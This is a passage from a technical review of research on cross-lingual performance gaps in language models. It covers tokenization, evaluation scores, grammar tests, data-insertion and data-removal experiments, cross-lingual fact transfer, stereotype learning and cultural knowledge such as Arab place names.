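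The paper's figures give another reason for doubt. If agglutinative languages need 3.5% more tokens for the same content, matching by tokens gave them only about 3% less content. On the learning curve in the example above, that would raise the removable part of the error by less than 2%. The 3.5% figure is an average that hides differences between languages, but it is unlikely that such a small shortage caused a robust gap or that correcting it removed one.

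Something else may have changed the result, because the Goldfish comparison differed from the earlier one in several ways. Poelman and colleagues list six things that studies of this kind should control:

- the set of languages
- how researchers group them
- the tokenization algorithm
- the size of the vocabulary relative to the amount of data
- the kind of text
- the score used to compare languages.

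The tokenizers had vocabularies of 50,000 tokens, up from 32,000, and were trained on far more text. The languages also changed, and only three appear in all three of Arnett and Bergen's tests. The last test covered 149 languages rather than 154 because the software silently dropped those with missing values.

To isolate the effect of the byte premium, Poelman and colleagues propose training two models for each language, one on 10 MB of text and the other on 10 MB times the byte premium. Both would use the same tokenizer and test set. Researchers could then check whether the gap was significantly smaller for the models trained on the adjusted amounts.

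Four Goldfish models had perplexities above 300, while most were between 110 and 140. Three of the four were for agglutinative languages, so part of the 11-point difference may come from a few bad models. But extreme values also increase the variance, which makes a real difference harder to detect. Without them, the difference might be smaller but statistically significant.

The finding about word boundaries is also less secure than it looks, because Arnett and Bergen checked only one boundary per word, usually the one between the stem and its endings, and did not penalize extra cuts. A tokenizer would get full marks for splitting "gathered" into single letters, or for keeping *ları* in one piece in *arabaları*, which misses the boundary between the plural and the object ending. When Poelman and colleagues counted all boundaries and penalized wrong cuts, scores ranged from 25 to 56 out of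 100 in three agglutinative languages and from 16 to 43 in ten fusional ones. Neither group was consistently better, so badly placed cuts could still explain part of the gap.

Poelman and colleagues also object that a writing system is part of a language. If word structure affects how many bytes a language needs, adjusting for bytes may also remove some of the effect of word structure. The objection is weaker if the aim is to match content, since the extra bytes express nothing that the English text lacks. But training on those bytes does give a model more examples of the language's endings, which it may need.

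### Which score to compare

Perplexity depends on how many tokens a text is split into, so it may not be comparable across languages even when the training text is perfectly matched. If the Goldfish figures are ordinary perplexities, the average surprisal per token was only 1.6% higher in agglutinative languages. If those languages also used 3.5% more tokens, as they did with the earlier tokenizers, their total surprisal for the same content would be about 5% higher, and perplexity would understate the gap.

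*Apples to Apples?* (2026) measured how much such choices matter. It tested 50 small GPT-2 models in ten languages, with five vocabulary sizes for each. Each model was trained on its own language's part of a collection of translations, about 20 million words per language, so the content was equal without any estimate of byte premiums. Perplexity correlated at −0.93 with the number of tokens. Models with small vocabularies looked better regardless of language because their tokenizers split the text into more tokens.

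Dividing total surprisal by the number of bytes still distorted the comparison. This score had a correlation of −0.94 with the number of bytes in the test text, so languages that needed more bytes looked easier, and Chinese, which needed few, always came last. Total surprisal over a translated sentence was clearly the least distorted score. It had no significant correlation with the number of characters, bytes or tokens, although the correlation with characters was −0.38 and a test with only ten languages could easily miss a moderate bias. The recommendation in *The Roots of Performance Disparity* to use scores per character or per byte, as more robust than perplexity, now looks wrong for comparisons between languages.

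Total surprisal still depends on how the translator phrased the sentence. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, illustrate this with a Spanish question about whether someone plays chess. Suppose its perplexity is 20, while "Do you know how to play chess" scores 22 and "Can you play chess" scores 18. Spanish then looks easier than English if the test uses the first translation and harder if it uses the second. The two translations mean the same thing, but a model predicts words, so it can assign them different probabilities.

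The Bibles show how large this effect can be. Difficulty had a standard deviation of 0.076 across all 106 of them, and of about 0.05 across the 11 in German. Two translations into the same language can therefore easily differ by 5% in surprisal. When a test has only one translation per language, a difference of that size is weak evidence that one language is harder to model than another. The Bible may be an extreme case, because its translations differ so much in age and style. Across four English versions of the same modern texts, the standard deviation was 0.01 for models that read subword tokens.

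### Predicting difficulty from pairs of tokens

Sorting languages into two groups hides most of the variation between them, so Poelman and colleagues propose a graded measure. For each token, they look at which other tokens come next to it inside words. They count how many different ones occur and calculate how evenly they occur. For the tokens that follow a token t, evenness is

η(t) = −(1/H₀) Σ p(t′ | t) log₂ p(t′ | t),

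where p(t′ | t) is the share of cases in which t′ comes next and H₀ is the highest value the sum could reach. If a token has 1,000 recorded followers, H₀ is about 10 bits. Four equally common followers give 2 bits, so η is 0.2. If one of the four accounts for 97% of cases and the others for 1% each, η is only 0.02, and a model can almost always guess what comes next.

On translated parliamentary text, average η was lowest in English, at 0.16, and highest in Estonian, Hungarian and Finnish, at 0.37 to 0.40. Fusional languages fell in between, with German at 0.26 and Lithuanian at 0.34. The averages therefore match the traditional groups but form a continuous scale. η resembles the local entropy that made reordered English harder to learn, except that it is computed only within words and gives rare and common tokens equal weight.

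Poelman and colleagues suggest that more numerous and more evenly matched options raise perplexity, which would explain the gap between the two groups. They haven't tested this on trained models, and the older results only partly fit this explanation. English was easy and Hungarian hard for Mielke and colleagues' models, as the measure predicts. But Lithuanian was among the easiest languages and German the hardest, although η is higher in Lithuanian. This doesn't decisively refute the explanation, because η depends on the tokenizer and the two studies used different ones. That dependence also means that a high η could reflect an intrinsic difficulty or a pipeline effect.

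### How far design choices explain the gap

Shani and colleagues attribute gaps between languages mainly to design choices. They argue that rich word structure can be harmful with one tokenizer or amount of data and nearly harmless with another. Their evidence for this varies in strength.

They note that the effect of inflection in the 2018 study largely disappeared when the researchers replaced each word with its dictionary form. But this removes the endings the model had to predict, so it shows that the difficulty lies in the endings without explaining why. Better evidence comes from studies in which tokenizers that split words into meaningful parts reduced the gap. Those studies changed the tokenizer but not the language, so the part of the gap that closed was a pipeline effect. The rest could still be intrinsic.

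The survey also relies on Arnett and Bergen for the claim that word structure matters much less once the amount of text is properly matched. It cites them again for a similar claim about languages with large vocabularies, although they compared types of word structure and did not measure vocabulary richness. The evidence therefore supports the view that tokenizers cause some of the gap, but it doesn't show that a well-designed model would learn all languages equally easily.

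### Grammar at equal amounts of content

Tests of grammar avoid some of the problems with perplexity because they compare the probabilities a model gives to two sentences in the same language. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) does this for 33 languages, using words like "anymore" and "ever", which usually need a negation or a question. A model passes an item if it gives "She does not drink milk anymore" a higher probability than "She drinks milk anymore". Random guessing would score 50%.

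The study tested 12 multilingual models with 1 to 70 billion weights, and Goldfish models trained on the equivalent of 100 MB or 1 GB of English text. It also tested a 5-gram model, which predicts each item in a text from the four before it.

| Language | Multilingual models (average) | Goldfish, 100 MB | Goldfish, 1 GB | 5-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.5% | 86.3% | 92.9% | 62.3% |
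| Icelandic | 77.7% | 76.6% | 91.5% | 53.2% |
| Slovak | 84.3% | 77.2% | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| Finnish | 90.9% | 95.2% | 98.8% | 89.5% |
| Turkish | 94.6% | 62.7% | 93.2% | 40.7% |

In the multilingual models, Icelandic was 21 points behind English and Slovak was 14 points behind. In the 1 GB Goldfish models, Icelandic was 1 point behind and Slovak was 3 points ahead. Both kinds of model were tested on the same sentences, so the sentences cannot explain the change. The Goldfish models have only 125 million weights, yet the Icelandic and Slovak ones did better than the average multilingual model. Most of the gap in the multilingual models seems to come from the small share of Icelandic and Slovak in their training text or from competition with other languages, not from the grammar. The test has 294 sentence pairs in Slovak but only 47 in Icelandic, so each Icelandic pair is worth about 2 points.

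This comparison uses 1 GB of text per language, far less than the English text used to train a large model. English scored almost 6 points higher with the multilingual models than with the Goldfish models, and nobody knows how well a model would do with as much Icelandic text as large models have in English.

*M-GATE* warns that a lower grammar score in one language doesn't show that the language is harder, because the test items differ between languages. For example, Finnish and Turkish are both agglutinative, but with 100 MB of text the Finnish model scored 95.2% and the Turkish one 62.7%. The 5-gram model solved 89.5% of the Finnish pairs but only 40.7% of the Turkish ones, so a few neighbouring words were usually enough to solve the Finnish pairs.

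One language's progress on its own items is more informative. Turkish gained 30 points between 100 MB and 1 GB of text, moving from 24 points behind English to slightly ahead. As with the crossing learning curves, whether researchers find a gap depends on the amount of text at which they match the languages.

Güven and colleagues also followed seven models during training on translations of the same 20 million words. All seven learned the pattern, but the Turkish model learned it last. Its accuracy rose above chance only at the fourth saved stage, while the models for the other six languages had levelled off by the fifth. Turkish expresses negation with a suffix inside the verb, so *yaptı* ("did") becomes *yapmadı* ("did not do"). Güven and colleagues think the tokenizer probably obscures this suffix. If so, the delay is a pipeline effect, and a Turkish model whose tokenizer always separated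 the suffix should learn the pattern sooner. Until that is tested, the suffix itself remains a possible cause.

### Do separate models learn similar representations?

Models could reach similar scores in two languages but represent information quite differently in each. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared the representations inside Goldfish models for nine languages. These models have the same design and were trained on the same amount of content, but they share no text, tokens or weights.

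The researchers gave the two models in each pair translations of the same sentences and measured how similarly the models arranged them, that is, whether sentences close together in one model were also close together in the other. The measure is 1 for identical arrangements and ignores rotation and overall scale. It averaged 0.78 across all 36 pairs of languages and fell to 0.17 when the researchers shuffled one language's sentences so that they were no longer matched with their translations. Similarity rose steadily as training text increased from 5 MB to 1 GB.

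Given equal content, models of Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic, which have much less text online, also arranged sentences in much the same way as the English model did. The resemblance was slightly weaker than for the larger languages, with an advantage of matched over shuffled sentences between 0.39 and 0.58, compared with 0.62 for French and 0.59 for Chinese.

Zhou and colleagues next looked for a single rotation that would map one model's representations onto another's. After rotation, the nearest representation in the other model belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation. Direct comparisons of vectors can therefore miss shared structure. In the even mix of cloned languages, the vectors of matching tokens had a similarity of only 0.02, but the two sets of vectors may have had the same internal arrangement in different orientations.

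The rotation also preserved facts that the German model could use. The researchers took the English model's activity at the name of one country, rotated it and inserted it into the German model in place of the activity for another country. This raised the probability of the first country's capital as an answer in German in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for activity from the German model itself and about half for random activity. The test counts any rise in probability, even if another answer remains more probable, and the researchers did not run it on the four languages with less text.

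Similarity varied between pairs even though the content was equal. It was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and greater differences in syntax went with lower similarity (a correlation of −0.64). The representations differ in structure, but this is not necessarily a defect. A Chinese model can be excellent without resembling an Arabic one, and similarity to English is a poor measure of how well a model serves speakers of its language. The test sentences were all translations, so this method would not detect how well, if at all, a Swahili model represents local customs.

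## Adding a known amount of training data

Two languages matched for the amount of text still differ in grammar, tokenizer and subject matter. Researchers can avoid these differences by editing the training text of a single model. They add a known number of examples of one construction or fact, train the model again with the same design and settings, and compare the result with the original.

If adding a small amount of data fixes a failure, the same model design can learn the material, so a shortage of examples was enough to cause the failure. If the failure persists, a structural cause becomes more likely, though the added data may have been too little or of the wrong kind.

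### What a repair can show

The inference is weaker because added examples are usually cleaner than natural ones. Researchers often have a language model write examples that show the target plainly. A real web page might mention a Basque custom only in passing, describe it incorrectly or contradict another page. So when clean examples fix the problem, we can't infer how many natural ones the model would have needed.

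If adding data fixes the problem, that doesn't rule out a pipeline effect either. Extra examples may make up for a bad tokenizer, just as Turumtaev's new loss function made up for most of a shortage of text. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a general procedure for such experiments, which involves choosing test questions, finding the training documents that bear on them, editing those documents, and repeating that part of training. They stress that a cause found this way need not be the only one. In their studies of factual knowledge and gender bias, existing methods for finding the relevant documents did not fully explain the models' behavior.

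Adding targeted examples also doesn't measure the effect of scarcity, because it may give the smaller group far more examples of one thing than the larger group ever had.

### Nine grammar tests

BLiMP has 67 tests of English grammar, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences. As in BLiMPPI, a model passes a pair if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on 100 million tokens of web text for 20 passes. The model scored below chance (50%) on nine tests.

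More text of the same kind does not reliably help. One of the nine tests pairs sentences like "It's herself that Karen blamed" with wrong versions like "It's herself that blamed Karen". GPT-2 scored 37.2% on it after training on 100 million tokens and 36.2% after training on 10 billion. Llama 3, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%.

For each of the nine tests, the researchers had a larger model write short documents in many genres, each containing a sentence of the target kind. They replaced 1% of the training text with these documents, which contained only about 3,000 target sentences in total. As a control, they trained another model with random synthetic text in place of these documents.

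| What the test covers | Web text only | Random addition | Targeted addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ever" after "only" | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
| "There" with words like "every" | 23.4% | 12.6% | 51.8% |
| "What" or "that" before a distant gap | 23.8% | 24.6% | 41.2% |
| "Ever" in questions | 30.8% | 25.2% | 44.2% |
| "Herself" placed before its noun | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
| Questions about part of a subject clause | 40.4% | 31.3% | 52.2% |
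| Echo questions ("You saw which film?") | 45.3% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
| Questions over two joined clauses | 46.5% | 40.7% | 62.4% |
| "Herself" or "themselves" after a distracting noun | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

Accuracy rose on eight of the nine tests. On each of those eight, the model trained with examples of the construction being tested also beat the ten other models in the study, most of which had been given examples of a different one. The overall pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

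With 1,000 pairs, guessing gives a score between about 47% and 53%. Despite the improvement, only four of the eight scores ended up clearly above that range, while two were within it and two were still below. Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that scarcity was the main bottleneck in all eight cases. The results support this well for the four scores that ended above chance, but for the other four they show only that adding examples helps.

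Very few examples can be enough to raise accuracy. Replacing 0.01% of the text gave the model about 30 sentences with an early "herself", repeated over the 20 passes, and accuracy on that test rose to 72.3%. Adding a hundred times as much text raised it only to 78.9%. Results on other tests were erratic. Accuracy on "ever" after "only" was 41.9% with the smallest addition, 31.0% with ten times as much and 69.4% with a hundred times as much, so any single score is weak evidence.

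The added sentences also followed the same templates as the correct test sentences. A model could have learned that a sentence beginning with "Only" often has "ever" later on, without learning the rule behind it. Testing the same rules in sentences built differently would show whether the model had learned them.

The test that did not improve uses sentences like "The actors who like Alice hurt themselves", where the wrong version ends in "herself". None of the three amounts of added text raised accuracy above 50%. Renduchintala and Bhatia suspect that the model is misled by the nearby noun ("Alice") and may need many more examples.

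Average accuracy over all 67 tests generally stayed level or rose slightly, but accuracy on some tests fell. Accuracy on irregular participles used as adjectives fell from 91.4% to 74.1% after echo questions were added, and accuracy on a test of quantifiers fell from 95.9% to 82.5% after questions with "ever" were added. A developer who adds text to fix one weakness should therefore retest skills that seem unrelated.

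### Familiar grammar with rare words

White and Arase (2026) reversed this design in *FreqBLiMP*. They kept the grammar of all 67 tests but changed how rare the nouns, verbs and adjectives were. In the rarest version, these words generally occur between once in 6 million and once in 60 million words of English. Across seven base models with about 4 to 72 billion weights, the rarest words made the sentences much less probable but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 points compared with common words.

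The average change was small, but results differed greatly between tests. On one test of the passive, which requires knowing which verbs take an object, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 65.8%. For example, "were lugged by" is correct but "were lolled by" is not, because people can lug something but cannot loll it. On subject–verb agreement, accuracy rose by 2.5 points. A rule about singular and plural applies to every noun, however rare, but a model has to learn verb by verb which ones take an object.

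Their results also help to explain why the small GPT-2 still failed one test after data was added. The seven larger models averaged 81.0% on that test with common words, so ordinary training text can teach this rule to a larger model. They reached 90.4% with very rare words, probably because common nouns and verbs often make the wrong pronoun look plausible. The small GPT-2's failure is therefore poor evidence of a lasting structural effect, though the larger models had both more weights and more training text, and we cannot tell which made the difference. On the test with an early "herself", the larger models scored about 36% with both common and very rare words. This is consistent with a shortage of examples of the construction in the training text, which 30 added sentences largely fixed.

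People share some of the models' losses with rare words. White and Arase asked three native speakers to judge 720 pairs. On the tests where models had declined, the speakers' share of correct choices fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with the rarest, and their share of "cannot decide" answers doubled to 32.5%. Counting only pairs that at least two speakers had judged as intended cut the models' decline from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

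The rare words in this experiment are also rare only relative to other words. If Llama's training text resembled the text used for the word counts, even the rarest of them would occur on the order of 100,000 times in 15 trillion tokens. The names and customs of a small group may occur only a few hundred times, so the experiment provides little evidence about scarcity on that scale.

### Invented facts in two languages

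Nobody can count exactly how often a real fact appears in trillions of tokens, especially when many pages mention it only indirectly. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing 2,048 facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks." They had a language model express each fact in hundreds of short documents, including advertisements, news items and forum replies. The variety matters because earlier work had found that models learn facts in a usable form only if they are trained on different wordings of them.

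The researchers trained models from scratch on text that was half English and half Arabic or Russian. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in all 16 combinations. They then asked multiple-choice questions and fitted the formula

accuracy in A = α + β_A·N_A + β_B·N_B,

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the model saw the fact in languages A and B. The ratio β_B/β_A is the value of seeing a fact in the other language, relative to seeing it in the language of the question. In a model with 360 million weights, 1,000 exposures in English raised accuracy in English by about 49 points. A thousand exposures in Arabic raised it by 0.3 points.

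Averaged over both directions, an exposure to a fact in the other language was equivalent to 0.9% of a native exposure for English and Arabic, and 1.9% for English and Russian, both barely distinguishable from zero. A model can therefore be trained on a fact a thousand times in one language and still fail to recall it when asked in another. Counting all text about a group, regardless of language, would overstate how much useful training data the model has.

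Gaber and colleagues repeated the experiment with cloned English, which rules out differences in grammar, culture and text quality as the cause. The value was −2.6% for the model with 360 million weights and −1.5% for the one with 7 billion. Both values mean that almost no knowledge transferred. When they forced each token and its copy to share half of their vectors, the value rose to 82.7%. Separate tokens are therefore enough to keep knowledge apart, which is a pipeline effect.

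However, these models were all trained on an even mix of languages, and the clones in Schäfer and colleagues' experiments shared much more in a 90/10 mix than in an even one. Small languages are always part of an uneven mix, so facts might cross over more easily for them. Nobody has yet tested invented facts in an uneven mix of clones.

One remedy tested on real languages changes only the tokens. It replaces each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary but keeps the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the value of an exposure in the other language from 0.9% to 12.6% for Arabic, and from 1.9% to 23.3% for Russian. A shuffled dictionary gave only 3.0% for Arabic, and spelling the Arabic words in Latin letters gave no benefit, so the shared tokens must also share meanings. The benefit was larger for Arabic facts asked about in English (17.9%) than for English facts asked about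 in Arabic (7.3%), although Arabic speakers would need the second most.

The size of these gains depends on the formula used to fit the data. Accuracy climbs quickly over the first few hundred exposures and then flattens, which a straight line cannot capture. A curve fitted the data better and put the value for English and Arabic at 0.15% before the word replacement and 0.49% after it. By that estimate, even after the replacement, 1,000 exposures in one language help only as much as about five in the other. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because the curve's parameters can compensate for one another. The replacement helps under both formulas, but the effect of model size differs. At 7 billion weights, the value without the replacement rises to 5.9% with the straight line but falls to 0.09% with the curve, so there is no firm evidence that larger models share facts better.

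### Removing facts from Persian text

Removing examples instead of adding them tests the same causal link, and this can be done with real facts. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) started with an English model of 572 million weights and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They chose 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, with 386 about subjects known around the world and 114 about subjects rooted in the Persian-speaking world. Each question offered the models the right answer and four plausible wrong ones, so guessing would give 20% accuracy.

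| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Full text | 46.6% |
| Random sentences removed, facts kept | 47.2% |
| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 40.0% |
| All sentences naming the subject removed | 32.4% |
| Those sentences replaced with neutral ones | 28.0% |

Removing random sentences did no harm, although it cut nearly 8% of the text, about as much as removing every sentence that named a subject. The drop to 32.4% must therefore come from the missing facts. Removing only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer had a smaller effect, probably because the model could still link a name in one sentence to an answer in the next. Counts of words that occur together in a sentence would not include such evidence.

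Putting the names back in neutral sentences that contained no facts lowered accuracy further. The researchers suggest that the model built a shallow Persian representation of each name, or that the repeated templates harmed the model.

Some knowledge carried over from English. When the Persian text contained no mention of the subjects, the model correctly answered in Persian 39.9% of the questions it could answer in English, and 24.4% of those it could not. This is more sharing than Gaber and colleagues found in their small model, but the two measures are not comparable, and some of these facts may be easier to guess in both languages.

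In English, the same model correctly answered 60.6% of the questions about world-famous subjects but only 21.1% of those about Persian-related subjects, barely above chance. The median world-famous subject appeared about 196,000 times in the English training text, while the median Persian-related one appeared 284 times. In the Persian text, the two kinds of subject were about equally frequent. The English model had learned very little about Persian-related subjects that could transfer, so better sharing between languages would not have helped much.

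Oji and colleagues also report that facts known in English carried over less often for Persian-related subjects (25.0%) than for world-famous ones (41.5%). This comparison is fragile because the Persian-related figure is based on only 24 correct English answers out of 114 (21.1%), about as many as guessing would produce. Six of those 24 carried over, and the margin of error on that share runs from about 12% to 45%, which includes the figure for world-famous subjects.

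The experiment doesn't show why English accuracy was low. The researchers argue that Persian-related facts are not inherently harder, because the original English model did about as well on them as on the other facts when tested in Persian. But that model had never been trained on Persian and was close to guessing, so it would have scored about the same on easy and hard facts. Scarcity is the most likely explanation, given a 690-fold difference in mentions. The experiment changed only the Persian text, so confirming this explanation would require adding English text about the Persian subjects.

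### The same association told in different ways

Two groups can have equal amounts of text that differ in kind. One may appear mostly in blanket statements ("they are poor") and the other in stories about individuals. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested whether this matters by inventing two categories: valins, who are poor, and pezzdens, which are fast. They inserted one story about them after every hundred or so ordinary children's stories and trained a model with 68 million weights. The number of added stories stayed the same, but their form varied:

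- Repetition stories stated that valins are poor and added no other traits.
- Stories about individuals described several valins who were all poor but differed in other ways.
- Exception stories featured a valin who was not poor and gave no reason.
- Context stories gave circumstances that made a valin poor or not poor.

Other models received a mixture of all these forms. To test what each model had learned, the researchers compared the probability it assigned to "poor" after different openings. The probability should be highest after "The valins with no money are", lower after "The valins are", about the same or slightly lower after "The short valins are", much lower after "The valins with a lot of money are", and lowest after "The rich valins are".

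The model trained on repetition learned a rigid association. It ranked the plain statement at least as high as the one with an irrelevant detail in 90% of comparisons, but a lack of money made it rate poverty as more likely in only 3%. The model trained on context stories responded more to circumstances but had a weaker general association, scoring 35% and 62% on the same two measures. Exception stories largely erased the association, lowering the first measure to 17%. The mixture gave the best overall result, with 51% of all comparisons in the right order, compared with 47% for repetition alone.

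More stories of one form might therefore not have taught the model what a mixture did. Training data could contain plenty of text about a group that appears mainly in stereotypes, yet lack text that teaches a model when the stereotype does not apply.

None of the models learned to distinguish a weakening context from an outright contradiction, ordering the two correctly in at most 13% of comparisons. Part of this failure may come from the design. "Valins with a lot of money" and "rich valins" mean nearly the same thing, so it isn't clear that either should rank higher. Mun and colleagues also removed the word "poor" from the ordinary stories and used it only for valins in the added ones, so the models had little chance to learn what poverty means apart from valins. The experiment had two invented categories and a handful of test sentences for each, so the exact percentages could easily change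 in another experiment.

Larger models trained on ordinary text had similar trouble. The researchers tested twelve open models from two families on 199 real associations, including stereotypes about nationalities. In the smallest model, with 14 million weights, a supporting context strengthened the association in 81.9% of cases, but in the largest models it did so in only about half. The association between Japanese people and hard work was among the three that both families handled worst. Models tended to do worse on associations that appeared more often as plain repetition in the training text, but these correlations were weak and not statistically significant.

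## Natural experiments and corpus counts for cultural knowledge

Planting facts in training text shows how a known amount of text affects a model, but nobody can plant every real dish and town in the training text of a large model. Researchers can instead search existing training text and check whether models do better on questions about the cultures that appear in it more often. They can also look for natural experiments, in which circumstances changed one cause and left the others roughly the same. The counts mostly support scarcity as the explanation for gaps in cultural knowledge. But the best natural experiment on cultural knowledge, as opposed to values, began with the finding that models do badly on some of the most frequent names.

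### Tracing answers to training documents

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, studied OLMo-7B because its training text is public and searchable. They gave the model openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and collected 300 continuations for each of 110 cultures. They did the same for clothing, then used a larger model to extract the dishes and garments from the continuations.

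Their method, MEMOED, tests whether the training text ties an item to one culture in particular:

1. Find the documents that support the link. The item and the culture must appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, and the document must name this culture at least as often as all others combined. If it names the culture only half as often, the two must be within two sentences of each other.
2. Divide the number of supporting documents by the number of all documents that mention the item.
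3. Compare this score across every culture for which the model produced the item. If one culture scores at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, the item counts as memorized for that culture.

Biryani passes this test for India, whereas roast turkey is not tied to any culture.

| | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures with at least one memorized item | 97 of 110 | 45 of 110 |
| Memorized items per culture (average) | about 11 | about 2 |
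| Share of answers that were memorized items (average) | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Correlation of memorized items with documents naming the culture | 0.67 | 0.54 |

About 42% of the model's food answers for Mexico were memorized items, compared with none for Trinidad and Tobago. Most answers for most cultures were generic, such as chicken, rice or T-shirts. The model also gave answers that belonged to better-documented cultures, such as kimonos for Koreans. When more documents about food or clothing mentioned a culture, its memorized items appeared more often in answers about other cultures (correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing).

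These results support data scarcity as an explanation, but less strongly than the correlations suggest, because the method itself produces part of the correlation. A culture that appears in more documents tends to have more supporting documents for any dish, so it is more likely to pass the test even if the model's answers stay the same.

The threshold also makes shared dishes less likely to count as memorized. One value among n can be at most √(n − 1) standard deviations above their average. For seven cultures that maximum is 2.45, which is below the threshold, so a dish that the model produced for six or seven cultures can never count as memorized. Li and colleagues used a different rule for five or fewer. If five neighbouring cultures shared a dish equally, the model would have to produce it for at least 39 cultures before it could count for any of the five. This may partly explain why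 Qatar and Yemen, which share many dishes with their neighbours, are near the bottom for food.

A low share of memorized items also doesn't mean that the answers are poor. The United States appears very often in the training text, and the model has memorized many American garments, yet only about 3% of its answers about American clothing contained one. Nearly all the rest were generic items like jeans, which many Americans do wear. Still, given the results of planting facts in small models, a shortage of text is the most natural explanation for why the model gave no memorized items for Trinidadian food.

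### The same names in Arabic and English

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, compared how well models recognise Arab and Western names. They collected 58,086 names of places, people, dishes, drinks, authors, sports clubs and religious sites, each in Arabic and English. In their main test, a model reads a social-media post that contains one of the names and has to pick it out. Because the answer is in the post, the model only has to recognise that a word is, for example, a place name, without recalling any facts about the place. Arab and Western names appear in the same posts, so differences between posts cannot cause a gap between them.

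Llama-3.3-70B gave the following share of correct answers.

| Kind of name | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.66% | 95.59% | 98.58% | 99.89% |
| Women's names | 63.38% | 77.39% | 99.86% | 99.14% |
| Sports clubs | 68.58% | 79.01% | 92.77% | 96.02% |
| Men's names | 75.45% | 76.23% | 99.43% | 99.78% |
| Dishes | 84.08% | 84.71% | 95.84% | 98.21% |
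| Drinks | 82.65% | 78.19% | 99.14% | 97.71% |

In Arabic, the model found Western places more often than Arab ones, by 14.9 points, while in English the gap was only 1.3 points. In Arabic, however, the gap was tiny for dishes and men's names, and the model found Arab drinks more often than Western ones.

A general shortage of Arabic text about Arab places probably doesn't explain the gap, because people writing in Arabic presumably mention Arab places more often than Western ones. English text crowding out Arabic in a shared model doesn't explain it either, because ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic, scored 60 out of 100 for Arab places and 89 for Western ones on a similar test.

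Naous and Xu then counted how often each Arab name occurs in mC4, a public collection of web text. Models did best on names that occurred between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. They often did worse on names with fewer than ten occurrences, as expected if scarce data hurts performance. But accuracy also dropped for names that occurred more than a million times, and the drop was much steeper in Arabic than in English.

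Many of these very frequent names are also ordinary Arabic words. The dish *makloube*, for example, takes its name from the word for "flipped". In one case, a model identified the dish in an English text but missed it in the Arabic version, although it found "lasagna" in both.

Naous and Xu took the 100 most frequent personal names in Arabic and in English and recorded how often each served as a noun, an adjective, a verb or something else. The entropy of these uses was 0.80 bits in Arabic and 0.10 in English, where 0 would mean that a name always plays the same role. Capital letters, which mark names in English but not in Arabic, explain only part of this difference, because the English figure rose to just 0.27 when Naous and Xu ignored them.

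### Place names as a natural experiment

Ambiguous names may differ from other names in several ways, so simply comparing the two could mislead. A better comparison uses the history of place names. Many towns in North Africa and West Asia kept the names they had before Arabic spread there. The name Beirut, for example, comes from Phoenician and has no other use in Arabic. People named other towns with Arabic words that are still in everyday use. These names were all chosen long before language models existed, and they vary in ambiguity while the language, script, tokenizer and test posts stay the same.

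For each Arab country, Naous and Xu took the 100 most frequent place names in mC4 and used a dictionary to check whether they had other meanings. Llama-3.3-70B did worse on countries with more ambiguous names, and its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% for the most ambiguous. It did best where few names were ambiguous, as in the Comoros, whose place names come from the Comorian language. Its accuracy on Western places in Arabic was near 90% for every country. In English, the differences between Arab countries largely disappeared.

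Countries also differ in how much people write about them, but this should have made the result less likely. The Comoros are a small island state, so we would expect low accuracy there if data scarcity were the only factor.

The choice of places is a more serious problem, because Naous and Xu selected them by how often each name occurs as a string of letters, whatever the word means. A village named after a common word can enter its country's top 100 even if hardly anyone writes about it, so countries with many ambiguous names may have ended up with more obscure places on their lists. The English results don't rule this out, since a reader can tell that an unfamiliar capitalised word is probably a place name without having heard of the place.

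### Shared script and single tokens

Several other languages, including Persian and Urdu, use the Arabic script. The Arabic name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is also the Persian word for "weight". Naous and Xu found that models did worse on Arab places and dishes whose names were more common in these other languages. The effect was weaker for personal names, perhaps because many of them are also first names in those languages. This suggests that a shared string does little harm if it has the same meaning in both languages.

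However, Persian and Urdu have borrowed many words from Arabic, so a string common in those languages is often an ordinary Arabic word too. The study doesn't separate the effect of this overlap between languages from that of ambiguity within Arabic. ARBERT's large gap shows that ambiguity within Arabic can be enough to cause one.

Models also did worst on place names that their tokenizer kept as a single token, especially ambiguous ones, and better on names split into several. On single-token names, models with very large Arabic vocabularies did worse than those with medium ones. Naous and Xu attribute this to tokenizers that merge frequent words into one token, so that a town and an adjective spelled the same way enter the model in the same form. But they would also share the same form if the tokenizer split the word in two. Words become single tokens because they are frequent, and the most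 frequent names are often ambiguous, so single-token names may be hard for a reason other than tokenization.

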